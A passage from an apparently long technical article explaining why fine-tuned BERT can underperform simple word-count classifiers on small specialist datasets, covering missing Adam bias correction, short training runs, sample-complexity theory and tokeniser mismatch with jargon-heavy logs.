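The longer inputs matter because Häffner and colleagues had cut every text to 256 word pieces, which shortened 13% of them. Wang raised the limit to 512, lowered the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.00002, and halved the number of epochs to 10, so the jump from 0.60 to 0.77 isn't purely the effect of unfreezing. But a developer who unfreezes pretrained weights has to lower the learning rate, or large steps will overwrite them. The validation error was 1.23 after the first 500 updates when all layers were training, but it never got below 1.78 when only the output layer was. Training all layers took an extra 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

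A more recent experiment shows that results can depend heavily on which weights a developer trains, even when their number stays the same. *BEFT* (2025) fine-tuned BERT with little data, training only one kind of bias term at a time. A bias term is a vector that each layer adds to an intermediate result. Each layer of BERT computes a query, a key and a value for every word piece, then compares a piece's query with all the keys to set how much of each value to mix in. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where guessing scores 0, training the value biases gave a score of 40.2 and training the key biases gave 4.1. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all the comparisons for a given query by the same amount, and the softmax applied next cancels that shift. Key biases therefore have no effect on the network's output, and whatever those models learned presumably came from the output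 layer alone. A reader who saw only the 4.1 might conclude that BERT's pretraining was useless for the task.

### How few updates a small dataset gives

In most comparisons that pretrained models lose, they were fine-tuned for too few updates, which is harder to notice than frozen layers. Devlin and colleagues recommended about three epochs, and many researchers adopted that number regardless of dataset size. With 200 examples in batches of 16, each epoch has 13 batches, so three epochs give 39 updates. With 15,000 examples, three epochs give 2,814.

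The learning rate usually climbs from zero over the first 10% of updates (the warm-up) and then falls linearly back to zero, so it averages half its peak. Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into weight changes, normally moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. Over 39 updates with a peak of 0.00002, a weight can therefore move by about 0.0004. BERT's classification head starts with random weights whose standard deviation is 0.02, about fifty times as much, so it finishes training with almost the same weights. The model can still learn a little, because millions of small changes in the layers below add up.

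This probably explains why the BERT of Edwards and colleagues had learned so little from 200 texts.

### The missing bias correction

The original code for fine-tuning BERT had another fault, which is worst in exactly these short runs. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

new v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

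change in weight = −(learning rate) × m / √v

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small. Suppose that the gradient has the same value g at every update. After one update m is 0.1g, after two it is 0.19g, and after t updates it is (1 − 0.9^t) × g. In the same way, v is (1 − 0.999^t) × g². The correction divides m by (1 − 0.9^t) and v by (1 − 0.999^t), which recovers g and g² and makes every step exactly as large as the learning rate. Without it, each step is too large by this factor:

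(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t)

The factor doesn't depend on the gradients, because the correction only multiplies. At update 39 it is 0.984 / √0.0383, or about 5. The average m reaches nearly its full size after a few dozen updates, but v needs a few thousand. Since v is in the denominator, underestimating it makes the step too big.

| Update | Uncorrected step as a multiple of the corrected one |
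|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 6.6 |
| 39 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.03 |

With only 39 updates, training ends before it gets past the early period when the effective learning rate is too high. A run with thousands of updates soon gets past it. The warm-up lasts only four updates, so it helps little. After that, the effective learning rate climbs to nearly six times the value the developer chose.

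Zhang and colleagues found that Devlin and colleagues had left the correction out of BERT's original code and that most of the popular libraries had copied the omission. They fine-tuned the larger, 24-layer BERT with and without the correction, using 50 random seeds each way. The seed sets the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. On RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 pairs of texts where the model must tell whether one text implies the other, 48% of the uncorrected runs ended with an accuracy below 55%, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread in results between seeds on all four datasets tested. The uncorrected models also fitted their training data less well, so the problem was underfitting rather than the overfitting usually feared when a large model is trained on little data.

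### Failed runs

A fine-tuning run has failed if it ends no better than always predicting the most common class. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, examined such runs, also with the 24-layer model. The training loss stayed near 0.69 (−ln ½) throughout, which is the loss from giving each of two classes equal probability. Gradients are computed backwards from the output, so each layer's gradient depends on the gradient of the layer above. In the failed run that they plotted, the top layers received sizeable gradients but the bottom layers received almost none, so most of the network stopped learning. In the successful run, the gradients were also small until about update 70, then grew, and finished nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run. A run of 39 updates would have ended before that growth began.

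When fine-tuning fails, the optimisation probably goes wrong first, and large changes confined to the top layers then damage what the model learned in pretraining. Other researchers had blamed failed runs on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. But the failed models had never learned the new task, so learning it can't have caused the loss. Mosbach and colleagues put pretrained weights back into the top layers of fine-tuned models and measured how well the models could still predict missing words. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers usually brought the ability back in both failed and successful models, although the failed models had lost more of it.

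The other suspected cause was dataset size. Mosbach and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples from each of several larger datasets. Using 25 random seeds, they trained on each sample both for the usual three epochs and for as many updates as the full dataset would have given. On SciTail, where the task is to judge whether a sentence supports a scientific statement, always choosing the more common answer gives 63% accuracy.

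| Training examples | Epochs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,596 | 3 | 95.1% | 0.4 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 69.8% | 17.9 | 89.4% |
| 1,000 | 71 | 87.5% | 0.9 | 89.1% |

With three epochs on 1,000 examples, some runs reached almost 90% and others learned nothing, so a researcher who trained once might have reported either result. Restoring the number of updates nearly eliminated the variation between runs. It also eliminated the failed runs on two of the three other datasets and left only one on the third.

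These runs all lacked the bias correction, and training longer may have compensated by delaying the peak learning rate until the steps were closer to the correct size. The warm-up takes 10% of the run, so the learning rate peaks after about 19 updates in the short run and about 450 in the long one. At the peak, the uncorrected steps are 6.3 times too large in the short run but only 1.7 times too large in the long one.

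For small datasets, Mosbach and colleagues recommend a low learning rate, the bias correction and 20 epochs, enough to bring the training loss almost to zero. On RTE, this raised mean accuracy from 50.9% to 67.3%. Always giving the more common answer would score 53%. They saw no harm from overfitting even at a training loss of 0.00001, but they had about 2,500 balanced examples, so this may not hold for 240 records with a rare class. Twenty epochs may also be too few for a dataset that small, since they amount to only 300 updates at a batch size of 16.

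Failed runs in this strict sense don't explain every case where a pretrained model underperformed. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the 12-layer BERT, the version Ezen-Can used. An accuracy of 67% with 151 possible answers is also far from a failed run, since always answering "out of scope" would get 18%. A smaller model can still finish training well below its best score without failing outright.

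The training loss makes this easy to check. For the repair shop, a classifier that ignored the text and gave each class a probability equal to its share of the records would have a loss of about 1.20. If BERT's training loss is still near 1.20 at the end of the run, the model has learned little beyond the class frequencies, and its test score is not evidence for or against pretraining.

### Longer training and fresh top layers

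Restoring the bias correction isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues used the correction when they fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT on 1,000 examples from each of eight tasks. They compared training for three epochs (96 updates) with training for whichever number of updates, between 200 and 3,200, did best on validation data. They also tested replacing the weights of the top one to six layers, and of the small layer that produces the summary vector, with random ones before fine-tuning. Each score below is a mean over 20 seeds, in the task's usual measure.

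| Task (1,000 examples) | Standard, 3 epochs | Standard, longer | Fresh top layers, 3 epochs | Fresh top layers, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 52.2 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 78.6 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 80.5 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 45.9 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
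| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 89.7 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

Longer training helped on every task in the table, by 1 to 15 points. Tasks that involve comparing two sentences gained the most, and sentiment gained the least. If that pattern holds for specialist documents, too little training would hurt BERT most on the tasks where it should have the biggest advantage over word counts.

Surprisingly, discarding some pretrained weights can help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the top layers are too specialised in predicting missing words to be a good starting point for other tasks. This is a real but small drawback of pretraining, and most of it disappears with enough updates. On MNLI, fresh top layers added 14 points after three epochs but only about one point after longer training. Replacing too many layers lowered accuracy, and the best number to replace varied from task to task.

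Some published remedies for unstable fine-tuning worked partly by making up for the missing correction. When Zhang and colleagues restored it, penalties that keep the weights near their pretrained values no longer noticeably improved results. Fine-tuning first on a large labelled dataset for a related task still helped, but a specialist field may not have one.

Another common remedy is to train with several seeds and keep the best model. This helps up to a point, but with too many runs the choice overfits the validation data and test scores fall. Zhang and colleagues recommend five to ten runs. The limit could be lower when the validation data contain only a handful of rare-class records.

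### What the libraries do now

A developer who fine-tunes an encoder today will normally get the bias correction. The code for PyTorch's AdamW optimiser in Debian's archive computes it, and Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation lists that optimiser as the default. (At least one library had switched to corrected Adam by July 2019, so studies from around then may or may not be affected.)

The other defaults still suit large datasets. Version 5 of Hugging Face's library trains for three epochs in batches of eight, with a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and no warm-up, and version 5.11 keeps these values. SBERT's *Training Arguments* page also lists three epochs, the same learning rate and no warm-up for a library that produces sentence vectors. With the repair shop's 240 training records, the Hugging Face defaults give 90 updates.

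Skipping the warm-up has a drawback even with the correction. At the first update, the corrected m equals g and the corrected √v equals the absolute value of g, so their ratio is plus or minus one. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, in a direction determined by eight records and a randomly initialised head. Mosbach and colleagues got the most stable results by combining warm-up with the correction. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the default optimiser and a "linear warmup scheduler" as a good starting point for most runs, but the default number of warm-up steps is zero.

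An undertrained model is also easy to miss. By default, the library doesn't evaluate the model during training and logs the training loss only every 500 updates, so a run of 90 updates would finish before the first loss was logged.

### Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Developers now pretrain models on far more text than Devlin and colleagues used, and in at least one case more pretraining made fine-tuning harder. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a generative model with a billion weights, that were taken from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion word pieces scored up to 3% lower after fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before.

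Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so a change of the same size does more damage. They support it with a simplified model, a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. If random noise of size γ then disturbs all the weights, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the final pretraining loss by at least

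(2dγ² − σ) × σ

where d is the number of dimensions. The σ² part is the benefit of knowing the feature, and the rest is the extra exposure to noise. Strong features are worth learning, but once σ drops below 2dγ², each further feature does more harm than good. Fine-tuning isn't random noise, but Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning in the same simplified network.

Springer and colleagues also ran experiments closer to text classification, with models of 15 to 90 million weights that they had pretrained on up to 128 billion word pieces. After fine-tuning on RTE and on a set of question types, the most heavily pretrained models did worse than less pretrained ones on held-out examples from the same task, even with a learning rate tuned for each model. This did not happen with film reviews. They measured performance by the probability the models gave to the right answer,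 not by accuracy.

These experiments give little reason to blame this effect for BERT's defeats. The models tested generate text, whereas BERT is an encoder, and whether encoders show the effect seems to be an open question. The smallest models also had an enormous amount of pretraining for their size, and the larger OLMo, with 7 billion weights, showed no such effect up to 3 trillion word pieces. Still, a learning rate that worked for an older model may be too high for a newer one with longer pretraining, so it is worth tuning again.

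### What more updates cannot fix

Better training doesn't fully make up for missing examples. On SciTail, BERT's average score fell by 25.3 points when the training set was cut from 23,596 examples to 1,000 and the usual three epochs were kept. Restoring the number of updates recovered 17.7 points, and the other 7.6 were lost to having fewer examples. Even the best of the 25 short runs, at 89.4%, was well below the average with the full training set. On grammaticality, Zhang and colleagues got 63.0 with the full set of about 8,500 sentences and no more than 48.8 with 1,000, however they trained.

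Fine-tuning results still depend partly on chance. Mosbach and colleagues found that models with the same training loss can differ noticeably on new data, and their recommended recipe left a standard deviation of 2.7 points between seeds on RTE. With that much variation, a two-point lead over a word-count classifier in a single run is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model is better.

Neither team included a word-count classifier, so their results don't show that a well-trained BERT would have won the comparisons it lost. But they show that training for three or four epochs on a few hundred examples can leave BERT many points below what it can reach, which casts doubt on the low-data results of Edwards and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues. Word-count classifiers also lose accuracy when examples are scarce, so whether a properly trained BERT beats them depends on which model loses less.

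## Why simple models can need fewer labelled examples

A classifier built on word counts gives every word a fixed weight for or against each class, whatever the surrounding text. This assumption is wrong about language in general, but it helps when the labels depend on a few words. It rules out most wrong patterns before training starts, so the classifier needs fewer labelled examples to learn the right one.

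### Finding one telling word in ten reports

Suppose that the word "membrane" occurs in every report of a key-panel repair and in no other report. A developer who doesn't know this has ten labelled reports, five about key panels and five about other repairs, and looks for a word that occurs in all the key-panel reports and none of the others. "Membrane" passes this test. An irrelevant word that occurs in a fraction q of all reports passes it by luck with probability

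q^5 × (1 − q)^5

The chance that an irrelevant word matches the labels of ten reports, five positive and five negative, is 1 in 1,024 if the word occurs in half of all reports, which is the worst case, and about 6 in a million if it occurs in a tenth of them. If 100 of the 1,403 words in the GE texts occurred in half of the reports and the rest in a tenth or fewer, the chance of any irrelevant word matching would be at most 11%, so ten reports would usually be enough to find the right word.

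The number of labelled reports needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Each additional report roughly halves the worst-case probability, so doubling the vocabulary requires about one more report.

In the real GE records, key-panel repairs are so rare that a developer would have to label about 75 records at random to find five of them. And if some technicians wrote "keypad" instead, no single word would pass the test.

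### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Naive Bayes is one of the oldest text classifiers. For each class, it counts the share of training documents that contain each word, then adds up the evidence:

score for A over B = log(share of A / share of B) + sum over all words of log(p(word | A) / p(word | B))

Here p(word | A) is the share of class-A documents that contain the word. For a word missing from the document, the sum uses the share of each class's documents that lack it. The method is called naive because it treats words as independent within a class. "Key" and "panel" almost always occur together, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice.

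Logistic regression also has one weight per word, but it fits all the weights together. Ng and Jordan (2001) proved in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that the number of examples naive Bayes needs to approach its own best error can grow with the logarithm of the number of features (here, words). For logistic regression, that number may grow linearly. With unlimited data, however, logistic regression has lower or equal error, because it converges to the best linear rule and naive Bayes is itself a linear rule. Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate on small datasets and less accurate on large ones.

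The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each share separately. With m documents in a class, the chance that one share is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). Two classes and n words give 2n shares, so keeping the chance of any such error below δ takes

m = ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

documents per class. For 1,403 words, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to 582 documents per class. For twice as many words it is 617. The guarantee is far too cautious to be of use to a shop with 16 key-panel training records, but it shows how little the size of the vocabulary matters.

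Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets, including voting records and breast cancer cases, and it mostly held. In a few cases, mainly on very small datasets, logistic regression never caught up with naive Bayes. They trained logistic regression without the penalty on large weights that developers normally add, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. Xue and Titterington (2008) later disputed the theory, as Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative or Discriminative?*.

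This result shows that the number of weights alone doesn't determine how many examples a model needs, since both classifiers have the same number. Both are simple models, so the result is not directly about BERT.

The same seems to be true of large networks. Kasa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on nine datasets, using between 128 and 4,096 labelled texts as well as the full sets. Some learned only to predict the label, while others learned to model the text together with its label, as naive Bayes does. With 12 layers and little data, two kinds of text-modelling network beat the label-only encoder, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. Making the networks smaller did not help, since with one layer they all performed close to chance when data were scarce.

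Naive Bayes can also replace logistic regression as the output layer on frozen pretrained features. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the proof to more than two classes. On every pretrained image model they tested, naive Bayes approached its best score with fewer labelled examples than logistic regression needed to approach its own. But the models in which they saw naive Bayes do better with few examples and logistic regression do better with more were pretrained with labels. BERT is pretrained without labels, so it isn't clear that switching to naive Bayes would help it classify repair records.

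### When only a few words matter

The theorem for naive Bayes does not strictly cover the "membrane" example. One of its sufficient conditions is that a fixed share of the words carries information about the class, so the evidence grows with the vocabulary and outweighs the many small estimation errors. A single informative word may not provide enough evidence to outweigh them.

Ng and Jordan add one to each count so that no share is exactly zero. In the ten reports, "membrane" then has a share of 6/7 in key-panel reports and 1/7 in the others, so it contributes log 6 = 1.79 to the score. An irrelevant word that occurs by chance in three reports of one class and two of the other contributes 0.29. Seven such words favouring the wrong class contribute about 2.0 in total, which is more than "membrane" contributes.

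A classifier that concentrates on a few words avoids this problem. Ng proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that logistic regression with an L1 penalty can learn well from a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, whereas the more common L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Splitting a weight of 1 equally among four words cuts the L2 penalty from 1 to 1/4 but leaves the L1 penalty at 1. Unlike L1, L2 therefore rewards spreading weight over words that are only partly useful.

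The L2 version is one of a family of rotation-invariant methods. Rotating the data replaces the word counts with mixtures of those counts that preserve all distances between documents. This doesn't change the methods' predictions, so they can't exploit the fact that the answer depends on only one of the original words. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) shows that, with noisy data, such methods do worse than simple alternatives even when there are more examples than features. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the analysis to the logistic loss used in classification.

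These papers also cover neural networks with a fully connected input layer and symmetric random starting weights, but not BERT, which starts from pretrained weights. Standard SVMs and logistic regression with an L2 penalty are rotation-invariant too, so this theory doesn't explain why they beat BERT. It fits CatBoost better because its decision trees split on individual words, and CatBoost beat BERT on the Chinese hospital notes.

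### Must a model with 110 million weights overfit?

A common explanation for BERT's defeats is that a model with over 100 million weights must overfit 300 examples. The argument rests on splitting a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

When the same kind of model is trained many times on different samples of data, bias is the squared gap between its average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much its predictions differ from one training run to the next. In the classical view, adding weights lowers the bias but raises the variance, so a huge model trained on a tiny dataset should have very high variance and perform worse than a small one.

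One problem is that the argument also condemns the word-count classifier, which has far more weights than the repair shop has training records. Another is that variance doesn't always keep growing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning for Improved Bias and Variance for Large Pretrained Language Models*, cite a result for linear regression with p weights, m examples and noise of variance σ²:

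variance = (p/m)σ² if p ≤ m, and (r/m)σ² if p > m

Here r is the number of independent directions in the data, which is never more than m. For 300 examples, the variance is 0.1σ² with 30 weights and σ² with 300 weights. It is still at most σ² with 110 million weights.

Wang and colleagues also measured bias and variance in fine-tuned encoders. For each task and model they trained 25 times, combining five resampled training sets with five random seeds. Some of their results, in thousandths:

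| Task | Model | Bias | Variance from training luck | Variance from the data sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in cancer notes (10 very uneven classes) | Medical BERT | 80 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Order of events in hospital reports (3 classes) | BioBERT | 152 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | RoBERTa-large | 153 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa-large | 142 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
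| Choosing a likely cause or effect (COPA) | RoBERTa-base | 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Bias was at least 11 times the variance on every task. In the models that had trained properly, most of the variance came from the random seed rather than the choice of examples, the opposite of what the overfitting explanation predicts. On the general language tasks, the larger RoBERTa had more variance than the smaller one, as the classical view predicts, but usually less bias.

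The measured bias probably includes noise in the labels, and the measured variance may be too low because all five training sets came from the same data. Low variance isn't always a good sign. The model in the last row has a bias of exactly 0.25, the squared error of always giving both answers a probability of one half, so it apparently learned nothing in any of its 25 training runs. Too little training shows up as bias, which fits the evidence that short fine-tuning runs underfit.

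A much larger model also learned from very few examples. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model about 70 times the size of BERT, on 30 tasks. Median accuracy was 49% before fine-tuning, 67% with 50 examples, 78% with 200 and 94% with 5,000. They limited overfitting by keeping the version with the lowest validation loss from each run, but any developer can do the same.

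### A few hundred directions instead of millions of weights

Fine-tuning can work with few examples because it doesn't need most of the freedom that the weights offer. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, let the weights move only along d random directions:

new weights = pretrained weights + P × z

The vector z holds d numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. In their better version, some of the d numbers set how far each layer moves. They tested it on two paraphrase tasks, MRPC (about 3,700 training pairs) and QQP (about 363,000):

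| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

The often-quoted figure of 200 directions applies to the best model on the smaller task, and BERT-base needed about eight times as many. The 90% threshold is also lower than it sounds because it is relative to the accuracy of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. Always giving the more common answer on MRPC scores 68.1%, according to *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), so the restricted model would need only about half of full fine-tuning's improvement over that baseline.

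The more convincing evidence concerns pretraining itself. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks as they went. It fell steadily, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining, and it was lower for easy tasks such as the sentiment of Yelp reviews than for hard ones. They also proved a bound:

test error ≤ training error + a constant × √(d/m)

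The bound doesn't depend on the total number of weights. Its square-root term is 0.66 for BERT-base on MRPC and 0.24 for RoBERTa-large. With 240 repair records and BERT-base's 1,608 directions, it would be 2.6, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also covers only models trained in the restricted way, and nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few directions. The work therefore undermines the claim that BERT must overfit, without ruling out overfitting.

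More recent work also suggests that pretraining lowers the need for labels. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) prove for a simplified setting that better pretrained models need fewer examples of a new task. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a pretrained network the size of GPT-2 correctly solved over 60% of problems involving zero after training on 64 such problems. The same network without pretraining consistently needed more examples. Neither comparison includes a word-count classifier, which can still need fewer examples than either network if its assumption suits the task.

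### Keyword tasks and comprehension tasks

In a keyword task, the presence of certain words almost determines the label, whatever their order, while in a comprehension task the label depends on word order, negation or knowledge that the text doesn't state. If a fifth of the reports that mention a membrane describe it as intact, a rule based on "membrane" alone will be wrong about a fifth of the reports it selects, however many labelled examples the developer adds. Counting word pairs such as "membrane intact" helps only with phrases that occur in the training data. If a report mentions "unresponsive buttons" and no training report does, a word-count classifier can't use that phrase to predict the label, while a pretrained model may connect buttons with a key panel.

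The theories make different predictions about which tasks a simple model will win:

| Theory | Where a simple model should win |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes against logistic regression | Small datasets where many words each carry some evidence, as with broad topics |
| Learning with few relevant features | Tasks where one or a few terms decide the class, if the model can single them out |
| Classical bias–variance argument | Any task with little data, including comprehension tasks |
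| Intrinsic dimension | No particular kind, but a pretrained model should need more labels where its pretraining helps less |

The linear models' wins on some topic datasets best fit the predictions based on words. The classical argument does not easily explain the result on the surgical sentences, where ClinicalBERT outperformed the word-count models with only 400 examples.

Comprehension tasks can also take pretrained models many examples to learn. Je and Raffel scored each task by the average share of the possible improvement that Llama achieved across training sizes up to 5,000 examples, measured on a logarithmic scale. A score near 1 means a few examples were enough.

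| Task | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a medical sentence report a drug's side effect? | 47% | 95% | .66 |
| Does a legal sentence overrule an earlier decision? | 82% | 97% | .52 |
| Which of 77 requests is a bank customer making? | 33% | 93% | .43 |
| Is an argument logically valid? | 48% | 99% | .25 |
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 62% | 86% | .19 |

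Tasks in which particular words indicate the class are near the top of this selection, but the full list has exceptions, including the fastest task of all (.77), which required reasoning about the timing of events. A better predictor was whether the examples that were hard for the model pushed its weights in the same direction. Je and Raffel could estimate this from 32 labels. In a keyword task, each example of a class supports the same simple rule, so the examples should push the weights in similar directions.

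On all three of Wankmüller's tasks, including finding news articles about crude oil, classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled documents chosen by active learning (in which the model picks the texts to label) beat the best keyword lists by between 0.19 and 0.48 in F1. She had expected a short list to work when a few expressions name the thing of interest, as with a person or an organisation. A word-count classifier can learn many more terms than people think to list, so a keyword list can fail on a task that doesn't need a pretrained model.

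## How a mismatch of vocabulary and corpus weakens the pretrained features

A pretrained model can connect "unresponsive buttons" with a key panel only if its pretraining text used those words in a similar way. Specialist writing is often very unlike Wikipedia. For example, *Handling Extreme Class Imbalance in Technical Logbook Datasets* (Akhbardeh, Alm and colleagues, 2021) quotes the aircraft log entry "r/h eng #3 intake gsk leaking", which reports a leaking gasket on an engine's intake.

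### How the tokeniser breaks up a log entry

BERT's tokeniser first splits the text at spaces and punctuation, so "r/h" becomes "r", "/" and "h", and the six words of the entry become nine units. It then looks up each unit in its list of 30,000 pieces. If a unit isn't there, it takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of the unit, then the longest that matches the beginning of the rest, and so on.

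A model's vocabulary is built from its pretraining text. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) explains that the procedure starts from single characters and keeps joining pairs of pieces until the vocabulary is full, favouring joins that are useful for that text. Common words in books and Wikipedia end up as single pieces. An abbreviation like "gsk" is poorly represented whether or not the vocabulary includes it. If it is missing, the tokeniser breaks it into fragments of one or two letters, and if it is included, its vector probably reflects the drug company GSK.

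Gu and colleagues show how BERT splits some common medical terms. The last column gives the splits from SciBERT, a BERT-type model with a vocabulary built from scientific papers.

| Term | BERT | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|
| hypertension | hyper, tension | whole |
| lidocaine | lid, oca, ine | whole |
| naloxone | na, lo, xon, e | nal, oxo, ne |
| cardiomyocyte | card, iom, yo, cy, te | cardiomy, ocyte |
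| acetyltransferase | ace, ty, lt, ran, sf, eras, e | acetyl, transferase |

Splitting a word does little harm when the pieces keep their meaning. An example in the code of PaddleNLP, an open-source language library, splits "puppeteer" into "puppet" and "eer", which gives the model a reasonable start. The pieces of "acetyltransferase" are useless by comparison, and one of them, "lt", combines the end of "acetyl" with the start of "transferase". Other pieces are misleading. "Cardiomyocyte", a heart muscle cell, begins with the same piece as the word "card", so the model gives that piece the same starting vector in both.

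BERT's layers can repair some of this, because they recompute each vector using the neighbouring pieces. A model pretrained on thousands of texts about drug overdoses could learn what "na, lo, xon, e" means as a sequence. But a word too rare to get its own piece is usually also too rare for the model to have learned much about its sequence of pieces, and 16 key-panel records are too few to make up for that.

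Splitting words also makes the input longer. BERT's vocabulary produced 17% to 40% more pieces than a medical one on all 13 datasets that Gu and colleagues used. BERT reads at most 512 pieces. A report that takes 450 pieces with the medical vocabulary would take about 585 with BERT's if the increase were 30%, so BERT would not read the last 70 or so. This can matter for discharge summaries, but not for aircraft maintenance logs, which average 14 words per entry.

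### Familiar words in unfamiliar senses

Even when a word is in the vocabulary, the model may have learned a meaning that doesn't fit the domain. *NUKELM* (Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues, 2021) hid the word "water" in a sentence about nuclear reactors that use heavy water as a moderator, and tested how several encoders filled the gap. RoBERTa-base gave "metal" a probability of 25% and "water" 13%. SciBERT also gave "metal" the higher probability, 23% to 7%, despite its scientific pretraining. After further pretraining on abstracts from the US Department of Energy, both models gave "water" more than 90%.

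This example is only one sentence, and the larger RoBERTa got it right with 95% confidence and no extra pretraining. The sentence came from Wikipedia, which was part of RoBERTa's pretraining text, so including a specialist topic in the corpus isn't always enough for a smaller model to learn how its terms are used.

### What a word-count model does with "gsk"

A TF-IDF classifier gives "gsk" its own feature as soon as one record contains it, even though the word never occurs in Wikipedia. If the word appears in three of 300 records, its weight is log(100), or 4.6, twice that of a word in 30 records. If all three records belong to the same class, the classifier can already use the word to predict that class.

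A word-count model treats "gsk" and "gasket" as separate features. A classifier that has learned a weight for "gsk" can't use it for a record that says "gasket", or use a weight for "seal" when a technician types "seeal", as one did in the logs. A pretrained model starts with useful features for "gasket" but possibly none for "gsk". The word-count model should therefore do better in a workshop where everyone uses the same shorthand than in one where everyone has their own.

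Developers can expand the abbreviations before training, which helps both kinds of model but can introduce errors. Akhbardeh and colleagues used a dictionary that turned "gsk" into "gasket". It also turned "nm" into "new mexico" in an entry about a location near a runway, where the writer almost certainly meant nautical miles.

They then compared BERT with a convolutional neural network (CNN) on seven sets of logs. These are the macro-F1 scores without any rebalancing of the classes, from models they trained 20 times each:

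| Logs | Entries | Classes | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maintenance | 6,169 | 39 | .92 | .93 |
| Aviation accidents | 4,130 | 5 | .49 | .44 |
| Aviation safety | 17,718 | 2 | .57 | .50 |
| Car maintenance | 617 | 5 | .61 | .60 |
| Car accidents | 52,707 | 3 | .44 | .49 |
| Road hazards | 4,824 | 17 | .58 | .56 |
| Building maintenance | 74,360 | 70 | .64 | .63 |

The CNN beat BERT on five of the seven datasets, though by only a point or two on three of them. Akhbardeh and colleagues suggest that BERT did worse because logbook language differs from its pretraining text. That difference may have contributed, but the shorthand can't be the main reason, because they expanded the abbreviations and corrected the spelling before giving the text to either model. The CNN probably had a mismatch too, since the word vectors they list are GloVe vectors trained on general text. The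 only learning rates they give, from 0.001 to 0.01, are also 50 to 500 times the usual value for BERT. If they used those rates for BERT too, its scores could be too low for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

### Measuring the distance between two kinds of text

The simplest measure of mismatch is vocabulary overlap. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) took the 10,000 most frequent words of each field, excluding words like "the", and counted how many each field shared with text similar to RoBERTa's pretraining corpus. The overlap was high for news and product reviews and much lower for biomedical and computer science papers. This measure counts a word like "heavy" as shared even when the two corpora use it differently.

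The number of pieces per word is another easy measure of how badly the vocabulary fits. A developer can run the tokeniser on some records and divide the number of pieces by the number of words. This measure misses differences in meaning, because a short word that the model learned in the wrong sense still counts as one piece.

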